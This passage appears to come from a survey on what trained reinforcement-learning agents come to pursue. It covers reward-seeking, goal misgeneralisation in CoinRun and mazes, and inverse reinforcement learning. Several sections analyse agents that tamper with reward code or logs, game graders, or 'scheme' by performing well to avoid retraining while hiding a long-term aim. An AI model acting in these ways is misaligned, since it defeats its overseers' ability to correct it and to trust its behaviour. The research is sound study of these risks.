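Turner nevertheless predicted that standard training would not produce a reward optimiser by itself. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, without anyone having told or deliberately trained it to maximise reward. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by changing the code that computes it. A program that copies the expected answers into its code to pass the tests would not count. Turner calls this specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to score well. The standard is demanding, because even a program that cared about its grader's approval above everything else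 would not disprove the prediction if it never tried to influence the signal.

### Wanting what comes just before reward

Turner and a critic also disagreed about how an agent evaluates a plan it has never tried. In their example, an agent has learned to collect raspberries, worth 1 each, and then finds a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Turner argued that the agent might avoid the maze because it could foresee that eating the blueberry would change its tastes. The critic replied that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the reward, and that existing model-based programs would go for the blueberry.

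In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steve Byrnes considers agents that combine a model of the world with learned values, as he believes the brain does. Such an agent uses its learned values to judge a plan, and reward can correct those values only after the agent has carried out the plan. For example, people often refuse an addictive drug they have never taken, even though it would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes what their brains find rewarding to fit what they already value.

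Byrnes thinks agents tend to want noticeable things in the world that have reliably come just before reward. His example in *Reward button alignment* (2025) is a button on the wall that a person presses to reward the agent. Byrnes expects the agent to want the person to press the button if the agent already understands the world fairly well, can see the button, has experienced a few presses and has no stronger source of reward.

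Suppose the person presses the button after nine out of ten completed tasks, and every press brings a reward of 1. The learned value of a press approaches 1, while the value of completing a task approaches only 0.9, because a task is valuable only for the press that usually follows. The agent would get the button pressed without doing the task if it could.

The agent might know that joining two wires behind the wall would produce the same reward signal and still judge this a bad plan, because it would wreck the button it cares about. If it ever joined the wires, the reward would train it to want to do so again. But understanding the wiring doesn't give the agent that experience, just as understanding how a drug works doesn't make anyone addicted to it.

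A small change in what the agent can see might therefore change its goal, even if the designers use the same rule for giving rewards. If they hid the button and delivered the reward as soon as the agent sent a good email, Byrnes would expect the agent to find sending the email satisfying.

One reader of Byrnes's work thought this arrangement was fragile, because a slightly cleverer agent might trace its reward past the button to the wire and then the signal. Byrnes agrees that nobody can reliably predict how learned values will extend to new situations. An agent that wanted button presses might force people to press the button, build a robot to do it, or make more buttons.

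### The behavioural selection model

The arguments so far suggest several things that a trained agent might want. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a way to compare them. They use "cognitive pattern" to mean anything in an agent's processing that influences its actions. In their model, a pattern tends to gain influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. To apply this principle, they draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects.

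Their example is a program that learns to write code. Its reward adds up the number of tests passed and a score from a reward model, a second program that judges the work. A simplified version of the graph is:

actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence after training → long-term effects

"Influence after training" is how much a pattern affects what the program does once people are using it. An aim can be any point on this graph. For any such aim, Mallen and Shlegeris ask whether an agent that pursued it competently would also bring about the pattern's influence.

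A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself. To get it, the program has to pass the tests and satisfy the judge. Training then strengthens the pattern that produced this behaviour.

An aim further along the graph can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the program wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It can't do much about paperclips during a coding exercise. But if it scores badly, training will weaken the pattern behind this aim, and a later version of the program may not care about paperclips. The program therefore has a reason to earn as much reward as it can. Researchers use the term "schemer" for an agent that performs well in training for this kind of reason.

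The program could also earn full reward without a single overall aim, for example by combining a drive to pass tests with a drive to please judges, each at the right strength. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a combination a kludge. Some of its drives may be active only in certain situations, and others may be fixed rules that hardly look like goals, such as always closing a bracket.

In the example with ten faulty tests, the reward-seeker, the schemer and a suitable bundle could all get the reward on 100 tasks. The program whose goal is to write correct code, as its developers intended, gets the reward on 90. Training favours the first three over this program, but doesn't favour any one of those three over the other two.

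The graph can also show when an aim stops reinforcing itself. Suppose the program aims for a high number in the log file where the developers keep a copy of its reward. If the program can raise that number only by passing tests, it will earn real reward and training will strengthen the aim. If it can edit the file, it can raise the number without affecting the real reward, and training will no longer strengthen the aim.

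To predict which aim an agent will end up with, Mallen and Shlegeris also consider how likely each aim was before training favoured any of them. There are far more possible long-term aims than ways of wanting reward, which makes schemers more likely. But a schemer has to work out why reward serves its aim, and training may favour an agent that skips this step. An agent can act quickly on narrow drives, but they help less on an unfamiliar task where it could otherwise have worked out what would be rewarded. Habits from the original text training also persist. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward, so the intended aim may survive despite its disadvantage.

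Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge several limits of their basic model. It assumes that developers train a system and then release it, but in practice they test it and often train it again. This can weed out reward-seekers, but it could favour schemers that are good at passing tests. The model is also unlikely to help if the order of events in training matters a lot. For example, a program penalised early on for a crude cheat might never try a subtle version that would have worked. The basic graph also leaves out ideas that AI systems pass to one another through a shared memory. In 2026, Mallen added that the original account should have put more emphasis on reflection. A system that reflects on its goals may change them, and Mallen thinks this could matter more than anything in the graph.

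### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Turner's remark about mazes and sonnets suggests that thinking about reward should become more common as training becomes more varied. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a simple mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward, with probability p, or doesn't. If S is its average reward when it does and L its average reward when it doesn't, then overall:

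average reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Training can raise this by increasing p, if S is greater than L, or by improving S or L. Suppose p = 0.01, S = 0.6 and L = 0.4, so thinking about reward helps but the agent seldom does it. If a sigmoid controls each quantity, as in the one-number program, training pushes on p with a strength of p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.002. It pushes on L with a strength of (1 − p) × L(1 − L), or about 0.24, which is 120 times as strong. The agent's ordinary skill therefore catches up while thinking about reward is still rare, and after that it has no advantage.

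Now suppose there are 1,000 tasks. A skill learned on one is useless on the others, but a tendency to think about reward carries over completely. The pushes on p from all the tasks add up to about 2, while the push on each skill is still 0.24. Thinking about reward now becomes common before the skills do. If it had been ten times rarer at the start, this would have required about ten times as many tasks. Simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off.

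The result depends heavily on what carries over between tasks. Arithmetic is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with reward, so general skills could keep up with reward-seeking even in varied training. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that does think about it. This is unrealistic, because an agent that has worked out what its grader rewards still has to write the code. One reader suggested adding a penalty for thinking about reward, which could make it not worth learning when it adds little to ordinary skill. *Physics of RL* presents the link between varied training and reward-seeking as a hypothesis and proposes experiments to test it. It also counts an agent as reward-seeking if it wants reward only as a means to another goal, so the hypothesis covers schemers too.

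Varied training may not matter if all the motives earn the same reward. The research group Geodesic examines this case, with a single task, in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026). In its model, training changes the strength of each motive by:

α × (probability of the motive) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose that 80% of attempts fail at first, 12% succeed because the agent wants to help, and 8% succeed because it wants a high score. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. Both motives earn the same reward, but the more common one gets a bigger boost at each training step. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the wish to help accounts for about 89% of attempts and the wish for a high score for about 10%. Swapping the two motives' starting shares would swap their final shares, but the success rate would rise along the same curve, so nobody could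 tell from the agent's scores which motive had become more common.

Starting with little cheating offers less protection if cheating earns more reward than honest work. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest work earned an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earned 1. An agent that seldom cheated at the start first learned to work honestly, but with enough further training it would switch to cheating. Real language models may not behave like either toy model, and Geodesic proposes experiments to find out.

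### Observations that would separate the positions

All these motives can produce the same behaviour during training, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one test in which developers offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful or useless, and give it good reason to believe the offer. They call this an honest test because the developers really do give the reward. The table compares this test with two other situations.

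| What the agent wants | Reward for something harmful | An unfamiliar task and grader | News that rewards have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts | Works out what the grader accepts | May stop trying, unless it suspects it is still in training |
| A long-term aim | Declines if accepting would lead to retraining | Works out what the grader accepts | Keeps performing well if this helps it stay in use |
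| Several narrower things | Depends on which drives the offer triggers | Relies on what worked on similar tasks | Probably carries on as before |
| To help, as intended | Declines | Does what the user meant | Carries on as before |

Turner's view predicts that agents will usually turn down reward they could get without completing the task, even when they know exactly how to get it. His critics expect agents to take such reward more often as they understand their training better. If *Physics of RL* is right, more varied training should also make agents take it more often, provided that thinking about reward carries over between tasks better than other skills do.

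Byrnes's view needs a different test. After an agent has learned to seek button presses, the designers could disconnect the button and tell the agent they have done so. If the agent wanted the reward signal, it should lose interest in the button at once, just as a goal-directed rat stops pressing a lever when the food it earns loses its value. If the agent had come to want the press itself, it should keep trying to get the button pressed until a few presses had brought no reward.

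A long-term aim is the hardest of these motives to detect. An agent with such an aim and an agent that wants to help would both decline a reward for doing harm, the first because it wants to stay in use and the second because it doesn't want to do harm. To tell them apart, developers would need the agent to believe that nobody would find out what it chose, but an agent clever enough to have such an aim might suspect a test.

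## What do trained artificial agents pursue when the situation changes?

Researchers can test what an agent trained on a simple video game is pursuing by rearranging the game after training, so that aims that used to lead to the same place now lead to different places, and seeing where the agent goes. Offering it a reward or announcing that rewards have stopped wouldn't work, because the agent can't understand either.

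### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tried this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The character started on the left, and in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Training lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 levels with different layouts, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves.

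The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained from ten different random starting points behaved the same way.

This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to teach. If the coin agent had kept falling into pits, it would have shown a failure of capability instead. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from specification gaming, which earns a high score, because the coin agent scores low on a reward that correctly describes what its designers wanted.

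An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so the number it collects means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a crude program that only moved right, jumped right or moved down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could account for the small difference. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agents with one that couldn't see the coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often, so it may have had a slight influence.

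Very little extra variety in training changed the result. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin and ran to the end far less often. Another team repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that it was enough to place the coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels. The agent then collected coins anywhere in a level. So the network was quite capable of learning to seek coins. In the original training, running to the right had earned just as much reward, and it was probably easier to learn. (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from 2026, includes a proof that training that is ambiguous between two goals may produce this kind of failure.)

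### A goal or a movement tendency?

The experiment clearly shows that the coin was not the agent's main goal. It is less clear that the agent had any other main goal, such as going right.

The agent may instead have been heading for the wall, since the coin had always been beside it. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

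This was odd, because part of the agent did treat the wall as special. The training method uses the same rewards to train two components, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how much reward is still to come. The estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The component that chooses actions had learned something different, because if it had followed these estimates, the character would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

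The agent partly meets the working definition of a goal. It found its way through layouts it had never seen, so its movements depended on what stood between it and the right-hand side. But a few fixed responses, such as running right and jumping at obstacles, might produce much the same behaviour. The equivalent of the devaluation test would be to make the right-hand side worthless and check whether the agent stopped going there, but nobody did this. The agent that kept jumping against a wall seems more like a rat acting out of habit than one acting because it wants food.

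Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal criterion. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes:

P(path | agents) = Σ P(path | an agent pursuing R) × P(R)

P(path | devices) = Σ P(path | device d) × P(d)

By one criterion, an agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it gets little reward in the new situation and its actions there are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing some reward function than if it is a "device", which is a fixed rule for responding to what is in view. The comparison weights each possible reward function and device by how plausible it was beforehand.

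They checked the criterion on paths they constructed in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a direct route to the goal's former location was the work of an agent, and a probability of 0.07 for random wandering that sometimes joined a familiar route. They didn't apply it to CoinRun because the calculation becomes impractical in large environments. The result also depends on which devices are considered. In the grid, a device could respond only to the kind of square in front of it. If the list had included a device that keeps going right, that device might have explained the coin agent's path as well as any reward function did.

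Maze experiments by the same researchers are better evidence of something like a goal. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A tendency to move in one direction can't explain this, because the gem could be anywhere.

Another agent received a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was useful to collect every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

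### Choosing between objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training can be used to predict what it will pursue. Their agents moved through randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1, which encouraged short routes.

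The goal objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign and ring). Of 108 agents, some trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and the others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. A further 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that did not affect the reward.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They included a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair. Training had given the agents no reason to be consistent in these choices.

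To measure consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings give each player a score:

P(choose A over B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

Under this formula, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, A's score is 2 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that the agent will choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that made those first two choices but usually chose C over A.

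Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even between objects they had never seen in training. This doesn't establish that each agent was weighing up the two objects, because the scores would also be consistent if each object attracted the agent with a different strength, as a signal for food attracts a pigeon.

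Shape generally affected the choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that preferred red things to diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the general pattern to the type of image-processing network they used, which other researchers had found to favour shape. Langosco and colleagues used a related type of network, but their agent chose the yellow gem, matching colour rather than shape. Together, these results suggest that some features influence an agent's choices more than others, but not that shape always has the most influence.

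Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

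### Blocking in animals

Leon Kamin described a similar effect in animals in the 1960s. An experimenter repeatedly shows an animal a light before giving it food, until the animal responds to the light. The experimenter then adds a tone, presenting it with the light before the food. Food follows the tone many times, but the light blocks learning about it, so the animal typically doesn't respond when the tone later sounds alone.

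Kamin proposed that animals learn only when surprised, and the food was not surprising after the light. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* describes this explanation and notes that some researchers have struggled to reproduce blocking in rats.

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed the idea as a rule, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as:

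ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between one signal and the food, and ΔV is how much it changes on a trial. λ is the greatest strength the food can support, and α and β are learning rates for the signal and the food. ΣV is the summed strength of all the signals present. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that this sum was the crucial change, because the earlier equation calculated a separate error for each signal.

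Let λ be 1. If the light already has a strength of 1 when the tone first appears, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the animal learns nothing about the tone. If both signals are new and equally noticeable, their strengths grow together until each reaches 0.5. If the light has three times the learning rate of the tone, the light ends at 0.75 and the tone at 0.25, an effect psychologists call overshadowing.

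### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Brown and Young based their method partly on this rule, which they note also predicts blocking and overshadowing. They represent the agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and each shape, instead of modelling the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in its network. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If it is the only object present, the agent reaches it with probability sigmoid(v).

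They then simulate training on this small model. As in the one-number program, training pushes the probability of success up, but the model also includes a bonus for keeping some randomness, with a weight of τ. The push on v is proportional to:

(1 − τv) × P × (1 − P)

P is the probability of reaching the goal. The push falls to zero when v = 1/τ, so the goal object's value approaches 1/τ in training.

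If all features are equally noticeable, the result of a stage of training is simple. Each feature of the goal object changes by an equal share of the gap between the object's current value and the target:

new value = old value + (target − value of goal object) / number of features it has

In full, the formula is:

w′ = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

Here w is the list of ten numbers before training, and w′ is the list afterwards. φ marks which features the goal object has. S is a matrix, or table of numbers, that accounts for some features being more noticeable than others and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. Many lists of ten numbers would give the goal object its target value, and the formula moves w to the nearest one, an operation called a projection.

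Suppose all features are equally noticeable, all values start at 0 and the target is 1. An agent trains on a red cross, so red and cross each rise to 0.5. It then trains on a black cross. The cross already has a value of 0.5 and black has a value of 0, so their total is 0.5 below the target, and each gains 0.25. The table compares this agent with one trained only on the black cross.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
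|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Black gains only half as much value if the agent has already trained on a red cross. The blocking is partial because the cross had shared its value with red, whereas the light in Kamin's experiments had been trained alone and already predicted the food completely. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the same final numbers if λ is 1 and the learning rates are equal.

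In the example, a black cross is worth 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 after both stages, but a red cross is worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. Given both, the agent should go to the red cross slightly more often, about 56% of the time, even though it was trained most recently on the black one. Reversing the two stages would reverse this preference. If the goals shared no feature, as with a red cross and a black ring, every feature would end at 0.5 in either order. Brown and Young's agents showed the same pattern, with strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature.

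Some features were more noticeable to the real agents than others. If S takes the values Brown and Young estimated and all ten numbers start at zero, the formula assigns about 67% of a red cross's value to its shape and about 56% of a red diamond's value to its colour. This fits the two agents described above, one of which favoured shape and the other colour.

Second-stage training may also have had a weak effect because networks become less able to learn after long training. Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with research on this problem. But a general loss of the ability to learn would not by itself explain why, among agents that had all had a first stage of training, new features gained less value when the two goals overlapped. The agents' training scores support the same conclusion. Scores usually dropped when the goal changed, but some hardly did because the agents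 already pursued a feature of the new goal and had less need to learn anything else about it.

### How well the predictions hold

When Brown and Young fitted the method to all the agents, it correctly predicted the more common choice between two objects for 79% of pairs, excluding runs in which the agent reached neither. It also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When they estimated its settings from agents with one stage of training and used them to predict the choices of agents with two, the average error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing that all outcomes were equally likely.

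A version that used only the last stage did much worse, with an error of 0.264, so knowing an agent's most recent goal isn't enough to predict what it will pursue. A version that used both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.202, close to that of the full method. Blocking and other order effects are therefore real but explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each agent came from a single random starting point, so a surprising result for any one agent could be chance, but the large number of similar agents makes the general patterns more trustworthy. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it could not represent an agent that liked red crosses and blue rings but not red rings or blue crosses.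 Brown and Young hope to understand how successive stages of training shape advanced AI systems, but an aim such as honesty may not break down into features as neatly as a red cross does.

### Finding the situations that matter

Since a few levels with moved coins can prevent the problem, designers could train agents on more levels where the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different behaviour. But they may not know which levels those are.

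Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm to generate two goals from the new CoinRun levels, without rewards. Both goals fitted the original training, and they were roughly getting the coin and reaching the right side. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, up from 59.13%. The company that ran the study owns the algorithm, and the test covered only this game.

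Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing the training levels by the agent's regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return in the level

Ordinary training aims for a high average return. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the corner of 99% of mazes and elsewhere in the rest. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there gets an average of 0.99, while one that seeks cheese gets 1. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce either mouse.

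Minimax-regret training instead aims to make the agent's largest regret as small as possible. A second process, the adversary, selects mazes in which the agent does much worse than it could. For the mouse that goes to the corner, it would select mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1. A mouse whose worst regret is at most 0.01 must get nearly all the available reward in every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in general that ordinary training can come close to its optimum and still produce the wrong goal if revealing levels are rare enough, while training that comes equally close to the lowest possible worst-case regret cannot.

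The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds. One had cheese usually in a corner, one had cheese usually on a dish, and the third was a version of the keys and chests game. With ordinary training, the agents pursued the wrong thing in the corner maze and the keys game until about 10% of the training levels were revealing. In the dish world, 1% was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of levels were revealing. The most advanced method made new levels by editing existing ones. When it could also calculate the best possible return exactly, it worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

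Researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return outside a small grid, so the practical methods estimated it from the agent's best result so far in a level. In the keys game, good results in the revealing levels were hard to reach by chance, so the estimates were poor, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. Regret-based methods also tended to fail when revealing levels were extremely rare. When there were none, a method could succeed only if its edits could create some.

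The proof assumes that the agent can train in the revealing levels and that the reward is correct there. Designers don't need to know in advance what the agent might wrongly pursue, but they need a reward that is correct in unusual cases. In the earlier example of 100 coding tasks with ten faulty tests, a program that wrote correct code would have high regret on exactly those ten tasks. The adversary would select them more often, and training would push the program towards passing the faulty tests.

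Even with a perfect reward, regret measures only lost reward, so the method can correct a mistaken goal only if pursuing that goal loses reward in some available level. For example, a mouse that wanted cheese and a mouse that wanted the reward signal would both go straight to the cheese in every maze, wherever the adversary put it.

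## How far can behaviour alone determine a goal?

Nobody could tell a mouse that wants cheese from a mouse that wants the reward signal by watching them run through mazes. Research on inverse reinforcement learning examines how widespread this problem is. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or step, and looks for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a given policy.

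In this research, "reward" means a set of numbers that represents what the agent now wants, rather than the signal that trained it. A rat trained with pellets may have ended up wanting something else. The main question is whether even unlimited behavioural data could single out one reward function, a property called identifiability.

### Perfect agents in a known world

The easiest case is an agent that always acts optimally, in a world that both the agent and the observer understand completely. The observer also knows the agent's whole policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which reward functions fit such an agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition as:

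(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward for being in each state. P_π is a table of the chances of moving between states when the agent follows its policy, and P_a is the same table for when it takes action a. I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the value of each state under the policy, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The condition therefore means that in every state, the policy's action leads, on average, to a state at least as valuable as any other action would.

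Suppose a rat lives in a short alley with a nest at the left end, a passage in the middle and food at the right end. It can move left or right, and if it pushes against an end wall it stays where it is. The rat always moves right, and once it reaches the food it stays there. Let γ be 0.5, and call the rewards for the three places n, p and f. The values are then 2f for the food, p + f for the passage and n + 0.5p + 0.5f for the nest. Ng and Russell's condition reduces to two requirements:

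f ≥ p and (p + f) / 2 ≥ n

Many reward functions meet both. The last column of the table gives the rat's behaviour if somebody blocks the way to the food.

| What the rat might want | Nest | Passage | Food | With the food blocked off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the food | 0 | 0 | 1 | No preference |
| The food most, but also the nest | 1 | 0 | 3 | Goes to the nest |
| To be away from the nest | −1 | 0 | 0 | Stays in the passage |
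| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |

The all-zero function fits every policy in every world, because an agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy, and suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the version of this method that also subtracts a penalty, with weight λ, for large rewards. If each reward in the alley must lie between −1 and 1, the method maximises:

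3f − p − 2n − λ(|n| + |p| + |f|)

The method infers that the rat wants only the food if λ = 2.5, but that it wants the food and dislikes the nest just as strongly if λ = 1.5. The rat's behaviour gives no reason to choose one λ over the other, so the method gets a single answer by adding an assumption.

Collecting more data doesn't help either. Komanduru and Honorio calculated how many observations an algorithm needs when it must learn from experience how the world works. They guarantee that the resulting reward function will make the observed policy optimal, but the reward function in every row of the table already does this.

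The condition rules some things out if rewards depend only on places. For example, the rat might stay in the nest whenever it is there, but go from the passage to the food and from the food back to the passage. For this to be optimal, the nest must be worth at least as much as the passage, the passage at least as much as the food, and the food at least as much as the nest. All three values must then be equal, so the rat can't care where it is. If rewards can also depend on actions, the condition rules nothing out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy, in any environment, is optimal under some reward function, such as one that rewards the rat for doing exactly what it does.

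### Potential shaping

Some differences between reward functions never affect what an optimal agent does. Suppose r is the reward for a step from state s to state s′. Potential shaping replaces it with:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Shaping adds a state's potential to the agent's reward when the agent enters that state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. With discounting, these amounts cancel exactly for every state after the first, so over an infinite run the total is −Φ(starting state). The agent can't change where it started, so shaping gives it no reason to act differently.

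Suppose that the rat in the alley receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the food, and that the nest has a potential of 0, the passage 2 and the food 4.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0 |
| Nest to passage | 0 | 1 |
| Passage to nest | 0 | −2 |
| Passage to food | 1 | 1 |
| Food to passage | 0 | −3 |
| Stay at the food | 1 | −1 |

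A rat with the rewards in the last column would also go to the food and stay there, even though they look like the rewards of a rat that likes approaching food and dislikes being near it. Staying gives a reward of −1 per step, but leaving gives −3 at once and returning gives only +1.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada, proves that shaping preserves the best policies. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does too. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them. Shaping the all-zero function produces positive and negative rewards, so it can make indifference look like a goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward function trivial if every policy earns the same expected return under it, and points out that the all-zero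 function is only one example.

### Which ambiguities matter for prediction

An observer who only wants to know what the rat will do next doesn't need to choose between the two columns of rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise this point in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They work out which reward functions a source of data can't distinguish, even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same answer to the question the observer cares about.

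What the data can distinguish depends on how the agent chooses. An optimal agent reveals which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. A "Boltzmann-rational" agent reveals more, because it makes mistakes at a rate that depends on their cost:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × advantage of the action)

The advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. With β = 1, a rat that presses a lever 88% of the time and refrains 12% of the time must value pressing about 2 units more than not pressing. An optimal rat would press every time whether the difference was 2 or 200.

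Skalse and colleagues proved that the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent determine its reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which does not affect predictions of an optimal agent's behaviour, even in a new environment. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, which can make those predictions wrong in a new environment.

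Suppose pressing a lever brings a pellet half the time, and an observer has worked out that a press is worth 5 to a rat. The rat might value a pellet at 10 and an empty cup at 0, or a pellet at 0 and an empty cup at 10, or it might simply enjoy pressing and value both results at 5. If the experimenter raises the chance of a pellet to 90%, a press is worth 9 to the rat in the first case, 1 in the second and 5 in the third.

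Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action's effects change, the inferred reward function could assign any value to that action and still fit the old behaviour perfectly. This result requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Researchers often let rewards depend only on states and actions, which removes the ambiguity. But unless the pellet's arrival counts as a separate state, this amounts to assuming that the rat enjoys pressing.

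Most of these ambiguities don't affect predictions of what an optimal agent will do in the world where it was observed, but they matter when the world changes, which is when knowing the agent's goal would be most useful. Assuming a different model of choice doesn't remove the problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers optimal agents, Boltzmann-rational agents and agents that also value randomness in their own choices, and in all three cases many reward functions fit the behaviour.

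### Watching one agent in several worlds

An observer can deliberately change the world to expose differences between goals. For example, blocking off the food in the alley distinguishes the rat that also likes the nest from the rat that dislikes it. Amin and Singh asked how much an observer could learn this way.

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why a reward function might remain unknown. One is that the same goal can be expressed in different units, since adding the same amount to every state's reward or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number never changes what the agent does. To remove these differences, they subtract the lowest reward from each and divide by the range, so that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The other reason is that the experiments so far haven't distinguished between two goals that really differ. They proved that if the observer can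 change the effects of actions in any way, a small number of experiments will remove this second kind of uncertainty.

Gambles illustrate why this is possible. The rat that values the nest at 1, the passage at 0 and the food at 3 has rescaled values of 1/3, 0 and 1. The experimenter offers it a choice between being kept in the nest and a gamble that keeps it at the food with probability q and in the passage otherwise. The rat should choose the gamble if q is above 1/3 and the nest if q is below that. The experimenter could find the nest's rescaled value to within 0.01 in seven choices by starting at q = 0.5 and halving the remaining range after each choice.

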